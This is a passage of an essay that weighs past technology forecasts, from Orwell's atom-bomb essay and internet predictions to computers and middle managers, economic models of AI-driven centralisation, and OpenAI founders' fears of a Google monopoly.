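White was explaining the past, but Orwell made a similar argument about the future in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay published in *Tribune* about ten weeks after Hiroshima. He thought the urgent question was how hard the bomb was to make, because he believed that the cost of the dominant weapon determines who can resist whom. In his view, when the best weapon is cheap and simple, ordinary people and small nations can arm themselves, and rulers have to take them seriously. When it is expensive or hard to make, only a strong state can have it, and despotism follows. He called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical weapons", and muskets, rifles and longbows democratic ones. President Truman's remarks suggested that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort a bomb required, so Orwell expected power to pass into still fewer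 hands.

Orwell admitted that his rule would have exceptions, and large ones are easy to find. He credited the flintlock musket with the American and French revolutions, but flintlocks also armed the soldiers of Louis XIV and Frederick the Great, both absolute rulers. English kings won battles with the longbow and did not intend to share power with their archers.

Several of Orwell's forecasts were nonetheless very good. He repeated the general opinion that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years, and it tested one in August 1949. He thought the great powers would most likely agree tacitly never to use it on one another, though he noted that many people then assumed it meant bigger wars or the end of civilisation. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons but used none when they fought a limited war in 1999 or when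 they exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. Orwell also called the coming situation a "cold war", more than a year before American politicians took up the phrase.

He was also nearly right about which states would matter. He wrote that only three could still wage war on a grand scale and that there might eventually be only two, as there were for the next four decades. He borrowed Burnham's map of three super-states but expected China, not Japan, to dominate East Asia, though China was then poor and on the edge of civil war.

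His expectation that very few countries would be able to build a bomb has held up less well. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, including Pakistan and North Korea, neither of which is rich. That is still a small number, but cost explains less of the scarcity than he supposed. Germany and Japan could certainly afford a bomb, but have chosen to rely on American protection and keep to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

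Orwell was most clearly wrong about revolt. He feared that the bomb would rob "the exploited classes and peoples" of all power to rebel, but within about thirty years the European empires had gone. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and lost Algeria in July 1962. The United States failed to defeat North Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, although neither faced a nuclear-armed opponent. Not all the great powers became closed oligarchies, either. The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel all have the bomb and hold competitive elections.

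Part of the trouble with the phrase "dominant weapon" is that which weapon dominates depends on the kind of war. A hydrogen bomb dominates a war between great powers, but it is almost useless for governing a province where the population supports the rebels, since using it would destroy what the government wants to keep. In that kind of war the rifle remained the dominant weapon long after 1945, so by Orwell's rule the rebels had a chance.

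His correct and incorrect predictions also rest on different arguments. He expected a tense peace because states with the bomb could not conquer one another, which holds whatever the bomb costs, as long as both sides have it. He expected hopeless subjection because the bomb was expensive. The record since 1945 supports the first argument and counts against the second, so the essay's success in foreseeing the Cold War does not support its rule about costly weapons.

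Orwell's only claim about timing was that the new order might last indefinitely, as stable as "the slave empires of antiquity". He found it hard to see what could upset it apart from slow changes in population. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he didn't consider what would happen if one of the super-states collapsed. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke into fifteen countries in 1991.

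Orwell's rule is hard to apply to AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI more to electricity or the combustion engine, which changed many weapons and industries at once, than to any particular weapon. The rule also depends on how hard a technology is to make. Training a leading model is very expensive, but running a model that somebody else has released to the public can be cheap, so under the rule AI favours both the strong and the weak.

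### The internet and AI: citizens or dictators

Early forecasts about the internet predicted that it would strengthen individuals against the state. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, argued that technology determines how much anyone can gain by force. A government can tax a factory because the owner can't easily move it. They expected that once rich people could earn and keep their money online, protected by encryption, no government could reach it, and states would have to compete for them as customers. According to *Sociology and the Politics of AI* (Gane and Burrows, 2026), Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected states to withdraw from welfare, healthcare and pensions, and "low-cost automated agents" to replace stable employment.

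The sociologists Gane and Burrows strongly dislike the book's politics but credit it with remarkable prescience. Davidson and Rees-Mogg did anticipate algorithms selecting news for each reader, at a time when most people had never been online. Their central forecast about the state has been much less accurate. Governments in rich countries took on average about a third of GDP in tax in 1997 and take slightly more now. Computers have also made hidden money easier to find. More than a hundred jurisdictions now automatically send each other data on foreigners' bank accounts. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years.

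Some of what Gane and Burrows report also counts against the forecast. They describe two contracts held by Palantir, the data company that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded: one with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million, and one worth $30 million for an AI-based platform for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In both cases a state is buying more capacity to administer or police. Gane and Burrows argue that the movement around the book opposes democratic control over government, not government itself. That may well describe the book's present admirers, but it differs from the forecast that the state will run out of money.

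Thiel has called the book the most influential he has read. His preface to the 2020 edition describes AI as centralising, even communist, and cryptocurrency as libertarian. If he is right, two technologies that both run on computers and the internet have opposite political effects, and "information technology" is too broad a cause to support any forecast about the state.

Bill Clinton made the most quoted of the hopeful forecasts in March 2000, while trying to persuade Congress to open trade with China. He said that Chinese efforts to control the internet were like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". It was reasonable to think that a censor who blocked one route for information across the internet would leave others open, and that citizens who could read and talk freely would demand more from their rulers.

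China now has more than a billion internet users, and the Communist Party is still in power. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed part of the reason in 2013. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. The censors had removed about 13 percent. They had left a lot of harsh criticism of officials alone and concentrated on posts that might bring crowds into the street. The Chinese government didn't need to stop every piece of information to stay in power, though Clinton was probably right that no government could.

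By 2018 the fashionable forecast had reversed. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that twentieth-century dictatorships were handicapped because they collected information in one place, where no office could process it fast enough, while democracies and markets divided the work among millions of people. AI might turn this handicap into an advantage, because machine learning improves with more data and a dictatorship can pool everyone's. Harari presented this as a danger people could still avert.

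The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues tested a narrower version of the idea in *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China. They combined records of almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database of news reports. They looked for three effects.

- **Unrest on purchases.** In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, along with more of the high-resolution cameras it needs.
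- **Purchases on unrest.** A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because governments buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely for reasons that have nothing to do with purchasing. Weather that usually brought people out brought less unrest in places that had already bought more AI.
- **Contracts on companies.** Firms that won these contracts produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years afterwards than they had before, and the increase included products for commercial customers.

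The weather comparison makes this unusually good evidence that AI can help an autocracy suppress local protest, and that the autocracy's purchases help its AI companies. It is much weaker evidence for Harari's forecast. The study covers one technology in one country, whose state was already rich and well organised, and fewer protests in a city don't show that the regime is more secure. Showing that AI *favours* tyranny would require comparing what dictators gain from it with what voters, journalists and elected governments gain, which *AI-tocracy* was not designed to do. The study also doesn't test Harari's point about central planning, because recognising protesters doesn't help a ministry run an economy.

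An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute rejects sweeping forecasts of this sort, including Harari's. It treats AI as a "social technology", comparable to markets and bureaucracies, whose effects depend on existing institutions. It also makes a technical point that counts against Harari's forecast. Developers train models to do well on average, which makes them worse in rare situations, and their output may not show when a situation is rare. A dictator who relies on such a system will probably learn much more about ordinary grumbling than about new kinds of discontent, which are the most likely to bring him down.

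Events in 2025 were mixed as well. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights, found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row, which counts against Clinton's side of the argument. But in September, the government of Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms, and within a week a protest movement of mostly young people had forced the prime minister to resign. Some of the protesters then used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to debate and vote on who should lead the interim government. The average trend seems to favour states, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting what happened in Nepal.

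### Competition and the open door

Most historians and sociologists of technology came to regard determinism as a mistake, and many used the word as an insult. When they studied inventions closely, they found people arguing over designs and taking wrong turns. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, argued that they were right about the small scale but that determinism could still hold at a larger one. Explaining the idea in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said technology may merely open a door, but "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

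The mechanism is selection. Suppose a new technology gives its users a real advantage in wealth or war. Many groups may dislike it and decline it, but if one group adopts it and gains resources, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose ground. After long enough, most of the groups that still have power use the technology, whatever people originally wanted. Rulers who foresee this may adopt it early, so the pressure operates even in peacetime. The argument holds when the advantage is large and competition is strong, and when we look over a long period and across many groups. People have much more choice when their group is sheltered from rivals or when several designs work about equally well.

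Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gun-making under central control and Japan largely stopped developing firearms. Dafoe overstates this when he says the technology was forgotten, since Japanese gunsmiths kept making old-fashioned matchlocks. But Japan did fall far behind, and it remained independent for more than two hundred years. In 1853 an American naval officer, Commodore Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships, demonstrated his guns and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government imported Western industry and weapons as fast as it could, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war. In Dafoe's reading, the Japanese had a genuine choice about technology, but only as long as stronger countries left them alone.

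He takes a milder case from the historian Thomas Hughes. British towns long preferred small local power stations, which suited their taste for local government. The arrangement lasted until around the Second World War, when it became too costly and the country moved towards a national grid.

White's case shows that two well-chosen examples can't establish a general mechanism, but there is some broader evidence. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, describes a statistical study in which countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states and competition between them was stronger. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, as they must if Dafoe's argument is right.

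A little arithmetic shows why selection supports forecasts of direction better than forecasts of date. Suppose the groups that use a new technology start with 1 percent of the world's resources, and that their resources grow by 2 percent a year relative to everyone else's. The ratio between the two begins at 1 to 99, so the users hold half of everything after *n* years, where

1.02ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* ≈ 232

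If the advantage is 5 percent a year, they need only about 94 years. Any lasting advantage, however small, eventually puts the users ahead, so a forecaster can predict that outcome knowing only that the advantage exists. To predict the date, the forecaster would also have to know the size of the advantage, which people can seldom measure while a technology is new. Even if the size is known, the date may depend on something outside the calculation. Japan was hard to invade because it is an island, and nothing about steam power determined that an American president would send a fleet in the 1850s.

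Predicting who will win is harder still. Selection favours whoever uses the technology, and any group can become a user. If rivals copy the first adopter quickly, the technology spreads everywhere while the first adopter's share of power barely grows. Britain industrialised first, but by the early twentieth century the United States and Germany had overtaken it in manufacturing. China faced Western gunboats more than a decade before Japan did, in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, but took far longer to industrialise. An observer in 1850 who understood Dafoe's mechanism perfectly could have predicted that countries without modern industry would lose power to those with it. He could not have predicted from the mechanism alone that Japan, which had shut out most of the outside world for two centuries, would become Asia's first industrial power.

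Even the forecast of direction depends on competition continuing. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although he thinks the fear of falling behind a rival still motivates governments. If the leading states or companies agreed to hold a technology back, and could check that everyone complied, no rival would gain the advantage that forces the others to follow.

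## Computers, AI and the middle manager, 1958 to 2026

Burnham had expected managers to rule. In 1958, a few years before his deadline, the American professors Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would take power away from most managers. Their article's title, *Management in the 1980's*, gave the forecast a rough date. They were writing about middle managers, who stand between the people who set a company's policy and the people who supervise its daily work.

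### The 1958 forecast

Leavitt and Whisler used "information technology" to mean fast computers, mathematical methods for making decisions, and programs that would imitate human thinking, which people had barely begun to develop. Many large American companies had recently decentralised by letting the heads of divisions decide more for themselves. Leavitt and Whisler thought top managers had done this mainly because their companies had become too big and complicated to run from the centre. They expected top managers to take the decisions back if computers made central control possible again.

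Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, summarise the mechanism that Leavitt and Whisler shared with several later writers. On this view, middle managers mostly carry information. They condense reports from below for the people at the top, and they turn decisions from the top into instructions. A computer system can do both jobs, so top managers can bypass the middle. Leavitt and Whisler compared this with the factory, where engineers had already taken the planning of work away from the workers. They made four predictions:

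- Planning would pass from middle managers to specialists, such as operations researchers, and fixed rules would cover more of the daily decisions.
- Large companies would recentralise, with top managers doing more of the planning and innovating.
- Middle management would split. Many of its jobs would lose status and pay because they needed less skill, while others would move up into top management.
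- The line between the top and the middle would become harder to cross.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer compare the resulting company to an hourglass, with few middle managers between the executives at the top and a broad base of clerks and supervisors. In 1988 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that in twenty years the typical large company would have no more than a third as many managers.

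About eight years later, Leavitt himself reviewed the evidence with Klahr in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They reported that computers had replaced a lot of routine clerical work but had hardly touched top managers' jobs, and that middle managers "have not been swept away". Companies were collecting information centrally, but they weren't clearly making more decisions centrally. Some used the information to make decisions at headquarters, while others let people at every level use it to make their own. Klahr and Leavitt noted, a little defensively by their own account, that 1966 was not yet 1986. They still expected programs capable of something like judgement to spread within a few years, but such programs took more than half a century to become common in offices.

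### What happened to managers

Employment of American executives and managers rose 43 percent between 1968 and 1980, almost twice the 22 percent that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected (*Assessing projections of management jobs*, 1999). It grew more slowly than projected in the 1980s, but even the recessions at the start of that decade didn't reverse the growth. Arenson (1983) reported in the *New York Times* article *Management's Ranks Grow* that the country had nearly 9 percent more managers and administrators in December 1982 than in January 1980, although total employment had fallen by almost 1 percent and blue-collar employment by 12 percent.

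Managers' share of all jobs also rose, from 11.1 percent in 1983 to 16.0 percent in 2002, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Changes of occupational employment shares in 1982–1983 and 2002–2003*. The two figures are comparable because they use the same occupational categories, which the government changed just before 1983 and again just after 2002. The earlier change alone cut managers' measured share by 1.4 percentage points.

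These figures are weaker evidence against the forecast than they seem, because most people whom statisticians call managers are not middle managers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *About one in five workers have supervisory role* (2000), 9 percent of full-time workers were team leaders and 10 percent were first-line supervisors. Only 2 percent were second-line managers, roughly the people Leavitt and Whisler had in mind, and fewer than 1 percent were executives. The number of middle managers could have fallen a long way while the total number of managers rose.

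Evidence from inside large companies supports the forecast better. *The Flattening of Corporate Management*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study by Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf of more than 300 American companies with almost 50,000 employees on average. In 1986 about four managers reported directly to the chief executive, and by the end of the 1990s about seven did. Pay gaps between levels also grew as companies became flatter, which fits the prediction of a sharper divide between top and middle managers.

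As companies became flatter, some decisions moved up from division heads to executives at headquarters, according to later work by Wulf that the blog Organizations and Markets quotes in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy* (2013). Many people had assumed that flattening gave lower-level managers more freedom, but chief executives told interviewers that they had done it to get more involved. This upward shift is close to what Leavitt and Whisler predicted, and it began in the decade they named. But Wulf's later work does not show that computers caused it. Takeovers and foreign competition were pushing the same companies to cut costs at the same time.

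Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* calls the 1958 article "remarkably prescient". That is fair on recentralisation, which happened in some of the largest companies, but managers have not disappeared wholesale in the way later writers expected.

### Who controls the computers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies of information technology's effect on middle management and tried to explain why the evidence was so mixed. Seven studies found that the technology reduced the number of middle managers or had effects that implied a reduction, and nine pointed to an increase. Whisler's own interviews at 19 insurance companies, which were among the seven, found that computers had removed levels of management and moved decisions upward. A study of a shoe manufacturer found that clerical staff fell by 17 percent after computerisation while managerial staff rose by more than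 22 percent.

They thought the evidence for an increase was somewhat stronger, because the studies that found one were more numerous and mostly more systematic. But they were reluctant to choose a side, partly because the researchers had rarely defined "middle manager".

A study of 110 manufacturers in New Jersey suggested an explanation. Companies with computers at their plants tended to decentralise decisions, while those with computers at head office tended to centralise them. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that much depends on who chooses the systems. Top managers use computers to save on salaries and to get information that subordinates might hold back or slant. Middle managers use them to add staff to their departments, because their pay and status depend on how many people they manage.

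The kind of work matters as well. Where the top makes most decisions, middle managers do routine reporting that a computer can take over. Where they make decisions themselves, a computer removes the dull part of the job and leaves them more time for the rest. Combining the two factors gives four expected effects on the number of middle managers:

| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
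|---|---|---|
| **Top makes most other decisions** | Large fall | Small rise |
| **Middle makes many other decisions** | Small fall | Large rise |

To test the top left cell, they interviewed 15 managers at a highly centralised gas distributor they called Energy Inc. The government deregulated the gas industry in 1986, rivals entered the market and profits dropped. Between 1988 and 1991 the number of middle managers fell from 173 to 155, while total staff grew from 1,318 to 1,397. In one case the company gave the head of operations direct access to data on appliance manufacturing, which a group of middle managers had handled, and laid the group off two years later.

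Most of the software that made the cuts possible was already running before deregulation, but executives didn't use it to remove managers until competition forced them to save money. A forecaster who knew exactly what the software could do would still have got the date wrong unless they also foresaw deregulation.

A study of one company chosen because it was centralised cannot show what happens in a decentralised one. *Middle Management Downsizing* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1997) was a better test because it covered 155 city governments of both kinds. Cities with more information technology had fewer middle managers where authority was centralised and more where it was decentralised. This is an association, and the causation may partly run in reverse, since a mayor who already wants fewer managers may centralise authority and buy computers as part of the same plan. A further study by the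 same pair, *Exploring the role of information technology in organizational downsizing*, followed two cities and again found that outside pressure mattered. Both cities made only small staff cuts in 1985–1990, when the pressure was mild, and larger ones in 1990–1995, when it was strong.

If Pinsonneault and Kraemer are right, computers tended to strengthen whoever already made the decisions. In that case, Leavitt and Whisler could not have predicted a single direction of change for all large organisations from the technology alone. They would also have needed to know who would buy the computers and what the buyers wanted from them.

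### The same argument for AI

Recent writers have revived the forecast for AI. Renn, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?*, connects it to Burnham. He argues that large organisations have always needed a large class of managers, and that AI may let a few executives run them without one. His example is Uber, whose drivers take their assignments from an algorithm rather than a boss. He expects companies to direct their remaining managers in a similar way, but doesn't say when.

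Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the argument much more precise. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because nobody can gather in one place the necessary knowledge, which is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what her customers will buy this week, but that may have changed by the time she has explained it to a planner. They ask what happens to companies if AI can collect that knowledge.

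The model has a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom might run a café. Before any money comes in, each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters can make efforts of its own. No contract can specify these efforts in advance, so the three bargain over the profits afterwards. Ownership matters because it determines what each could earn if the bargaining failed. A manager who expects little from the bargain has little reason to make the effort. The best owner is therefore the one under whom the three create the most value.

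The answer depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times as valuable an extra bit of effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. When a manager owns her café, local autonomy, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that she can realise without headquarters. It runs from 0, where she can do nothing alone, to 1, where she doesn't need headquarters.

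The model divides the profits by a rule called the Shapley value. Imagine the three parties joining the business in every possible order, record what each adds on arrival, and take the average. There are six orders. For one of the managers, they work out like this, if we call the value of her extra effort with headquarters and one café 1:

- In two orders she arrives last. Her effort is then worth the same whoever owns the cafés, so we can ignore these orders.
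- In one order she arrives straight after headquarters. Her effort is worth λ if headquarters owns both cafés, and 1 if she brings only her own.
- In three orders she arrives before headquarters and has to work alone, because the model doesn't let the two managers team up without it. Her effort is worth α if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't.

Averaging over the six orders gives her an incentive of λ/6 when headquarters owns the cafés and (1 + 3α)/6 when the managers do. Central ownership therefore gives the managers the stronger incentive when

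λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés. So if the condition holds, everyone tries harder under central ownership, which therefore creates more value. With α = 0.2, for instance, λ has to exceed 1.6, so coordination must raise the value of effort by more than 60 percent.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose α is still 0.2 but λ is only 1.5, which is below the threshold. A manager's incentive is 0.25 under central ownership and about 0.27 under local ownership, so centralising makes the managers try slightly less hard. But it also makes headquarters try harder, so centralising is still better if headquarters' effort is valuable enough.

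So far the assumption has been that headquarters could run the cafés as well as anyone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point by supposing that each café is useless without its own manager's knowledge, which she cannot hand over. If only one manager has joined, headquarters gains nothing from owning the other café, so λ disappears from the manager's incentive. Her incentive is 1/6 under central ownership and (1 + 3α)/6 under local ownership, while headquarters' incentive is the same in both cases. Local ownership is now better whenever a manager can achieve anything alone, however valuable coordination is.

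AI changes this by turning what the manager knows into data that a company can copy. Headquarters can learn from sales records how loyal a customer is to peppermint ice cream. Once headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café, the original condition applies again and centralisation can be the better arrangement.

Even with the data, headquarters may be unable to analyse it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* similar managers, with a headquarters that can process information about only *K* of their cafés at once. The sufficient condition becomes

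λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI raises *K*, which makes the condition much easier to satisfy.

Nobody has measured λ or α for a real company, and the argument also assumes that AI doesn't change α. A café owner could use AI to do her accounts, negotiate with suppliers and plan her menu, tasks for which she might once have needed a head office. If that raised α from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold in the two-café model would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge a related possibility, that headquarters' knowledge could become as easy to transfer to the branches as the branches' knowledge is to headquarters. They think the gains from coordination would usually still favour the centre when the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.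 That may well be right for a supermarket chain, but it is less obvious for a firm of architects.

They discuss three other forces that could keep decisions local:

- **Knowledge that machines lack.** People still read faces and handle objects better in many settings, and they cope better with rare cases, for which little data exists.
- **Distance and uncertainty.** Even a company run entirely by AI would sometimes have to decide on the spot. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a reply takes as long again, so a rover there cannot wait for instructions. AI agents will also meet situations that nobody planned for and may need authority to act.
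- **Law and preference.** Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can stop companies from pooling data, and many people will want a human judge or pilot whatever the machines can do.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They predict larger companies on average, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They give no dates or sizes for these changes, and warn that they may be neither steady nor quick. They also don't predict how many managers there will be. A company could take every important decision away from its branch managers and still employ all of them.

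### The evidence so far

The best examples in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* are much older than today's AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, built a system at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Leavitt and Whisler had predicted almost exactly this for the 1980s. Walmart began connecting its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock.

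Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growth of large companies. The four biggest American retailers had less than 15 percent of sales in the 1970s and have more than 40 percent now. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Mergers and cheap imports also helped big retailers grow, and a market can become more concentrated without changing how much freedom branch managers have.

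Brynjolfsson's own earlier research shows that the link between computers and company size has been unstable. In a 1988 study, he, Thomas Malone and Vijay Gurbaxani found that investment in information technology shifted American business from hierarchies towards markets. Pinsonneault and Kraemer counted it among seven studies that pointed to fewer managers. The version published in 1994 linked such investment to smaller firms. By 2023, he and other colleagues were finding that the companies that invested most in information technology grew larger. Both results may be correct for their periods, but anyone extrapolating from the earlier one would have predicted the opposite of what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict now.

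Even if AI makes companies larger, its effect on managers is hard to predict. Bauer, Forsythe and Juarez (2026), in *The Occupational Structure of Firms*, used Brazilian records that match workers to employers. They found that managers and professionals become a smaller share of a company's staff as it grows. But larger companies had proportionally more overhead staff, a broader group that includes many managers, than smaller ones. A forecaster could use the same data to predict that managers' share of staff will fall or rise, depending on whether they assume AI will make existing companies grow or help companies with a lot of overhead displace the rest.

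Companies have started to cut managers, although they don't always give AI as the reason. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each division to raise its ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15 percent within about six months, and complained of too many management layers and meetings. When Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, he said the reason was culture, not AI, at least for now. Gallup's surveys of American workers found that the average manager had about 12 direct reports in 2025, up from about 11 the year before. This increase is consistent with companies becoming flatter, but it is small and could have several causes.

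### Gartner's forecast for 2026

In October 2024, the research and consulting firm Gartner predicted that "through 2026, 20% of organizations" would use AI to flatten their structure, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions" (Gartner, 2024). The forecast included both a number and a date, a combination that Leavitt, Whisler, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig all avoided. The period ends in a few weeks, and the forecast still can't be scored properly.

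Gartner's announcement doesn't define "organisation" or "middle manager". The 20 percent could refer to all businesses, most of which are too small to have middle managers, or only to large companies, which would make the claim far more dramatic. The prediction also includes only companies that *use AI* to flatten their structure, so someone would have to decide whether a case like Amazon's counts.

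National statistics can't show whether Gartner's prediction is right either. If the 20 percent of organisations employ 20 percent of all middle managers, and each eliminates half of its own, the total falls by 10 percent. If middle managers are still about 2 percent of full-time workers, as in the Bureau's older figures, that is 0.2 percent of the full-time workforce. The change of categories in 1983 moved managers' measured share of employment by about seven times as much. The official figures could easily fail to show whether a fall on the scale Gartner predicted had happened. A fair test would need staff records from a fixed sample of companies in October 2024 and again at the end of 2026, along with evidence of what they had used AI for.

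Gartner estimates that around 75 to 80 percent of its past predictions have come true, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In January 2020 it predicted that AI and related technologies would replace almost 69 percent of a manager's workload by 2024 (Gartner, 2020). The announcement's headline made a weaker claim, that companies would automate 69 percent of managers' *routine* work. Neither seems to have happened on time. In October 2024 Gartner was still describing the automation of scheduling, reporting and performance monitoring as a benefit that companies could expect from AI.

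## Which firm: forecasts of an AI monopoly

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger companies and more concentrated industries, but they don't name the companies that will grow. Since 2015, some of the people who build AI have named one company or group that they predicted would come to dominate the technology. As of December 2026, no company dominates the market for AI models, although Nvidia comes close to dominating the market for the chips that train them.

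### Why an early lead might grow

Foundation models are large AI models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains how a company's lead in AI could help it get further ahead. The main advantage, as already described, is that a company with more customers can spread the cost of training over more sales.

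Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, a little less than the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, and $10 a year to run for each customer. In its first year, a company with ten million customers spends $20 on each of them. A rival with an equally good model and one million customers spends $110 on each, so it would lose money if it matched the leader's price.

Other advantages may add to this one:

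- **Data.** Developers can use people's conversations with a model to improve it, which attracts more people. Vipra and Korinek thought this effect was still fairly small in 2023. Big technology companies also hold huge private collections of emails, documents and videos.
- **Compute**, meaning chips and processing power. Better models need more of it, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips.
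- **Talent.** Few people know how to build the most capable models, and many of them already work for the leaders. A newcomer has to pay them a lot to move.

Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, which means that one company can serve it more cheaply than two could. They expected intense competition among weaker models, which take less money and more common skills to build. They gave no date and named no eventual winner. They allowed for either a single leading producer or a small number, so three or four strong companies would be consistent with their forecast.

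### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI exists partly because its founders were afraid that Google would win the race to build AI. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Altman, Musk and several researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

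OpenAI (2024) later published some of the founders' emails to defend itself in a lawsuit that Musk had brought. The selection favours OpenAI's side, but it includes several dated forecasts:

- **February 2016:** Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" might not pass 50 percent within two or three years, but would probably pass 10 percent.
- **September 2017:** Musk was demanding control of a planned profit-making company. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told him they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and added that Musk might become a dictator himself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.
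- **January 2018:** Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Without immediate and dramatic action, he said, everyone except Google would become irrelevant.
- **December 2018:** Musk, who had left OpenAI in February, put its chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%."

Musk had good reason to be pessimistic. In July 2017, OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips that developers mostly use for training, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000.

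The December estimate also applied only "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". Tech Emails, an online archive of documents from the lawsuit, leaves that condition out of its headline for the email, which makes the forecast look much worse than it was.

Both execution and resources did change dramatically. In an earlier post on the dispute, OpenAI (2024) says the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, and a single funding round in February 2026 came to $110 billion. The research changed too. Altman's update to Musk in December 2018 was mostly about a video game and robot hands, with language as one item among several, and four years later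 OpenAI became famous for a chatbot. Since OpenAI did not carry on as it was, we can't score the 0 percent forecast as right or wrong.

Musk made a stricter claim in the same email, which we can score. He said even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." By press accounts, Microsoft had put in about $3 billion by the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That is less than $1 billion a year, and the first of it arrived seven months after Musk's email. OpenAI was clearly relevant to Google by then. Vipra and Korinek report that Google had long published its AI research freely, but after ChatGPT's release it began holding papers back until it had turned the work into products.

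Musk was right that competing with Google would take enormous sums. OpenAI's founders had worked out in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, and by 2025 Altman was talking about hundreds of billions in total. But Musk was wrong about who could raise the money. In February 2018 he thought that only Tesla, his car company, had any hope of rivalling Google, and that even its chance was small. The cost of AI did keep out newcomers without a rich backer, but Google had rich competitors, and one of them was willing to fund OpenAI.

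His estimate also did not include the probability of a dramatic change. If he had given such a change a one-in-five chance, and OpenAI an even chance of success afterwards, his overall estimate would have been 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5), not zero.

The fear of a single winner also influenced OpenAI's structure. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that capping investors' returns had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but didn't "in a world of many great AGI companies". This explanation was convenient, because ordinary shares make it easier to raise money, but it described the 2025 market accurately.

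### A memo that predicted the opposite

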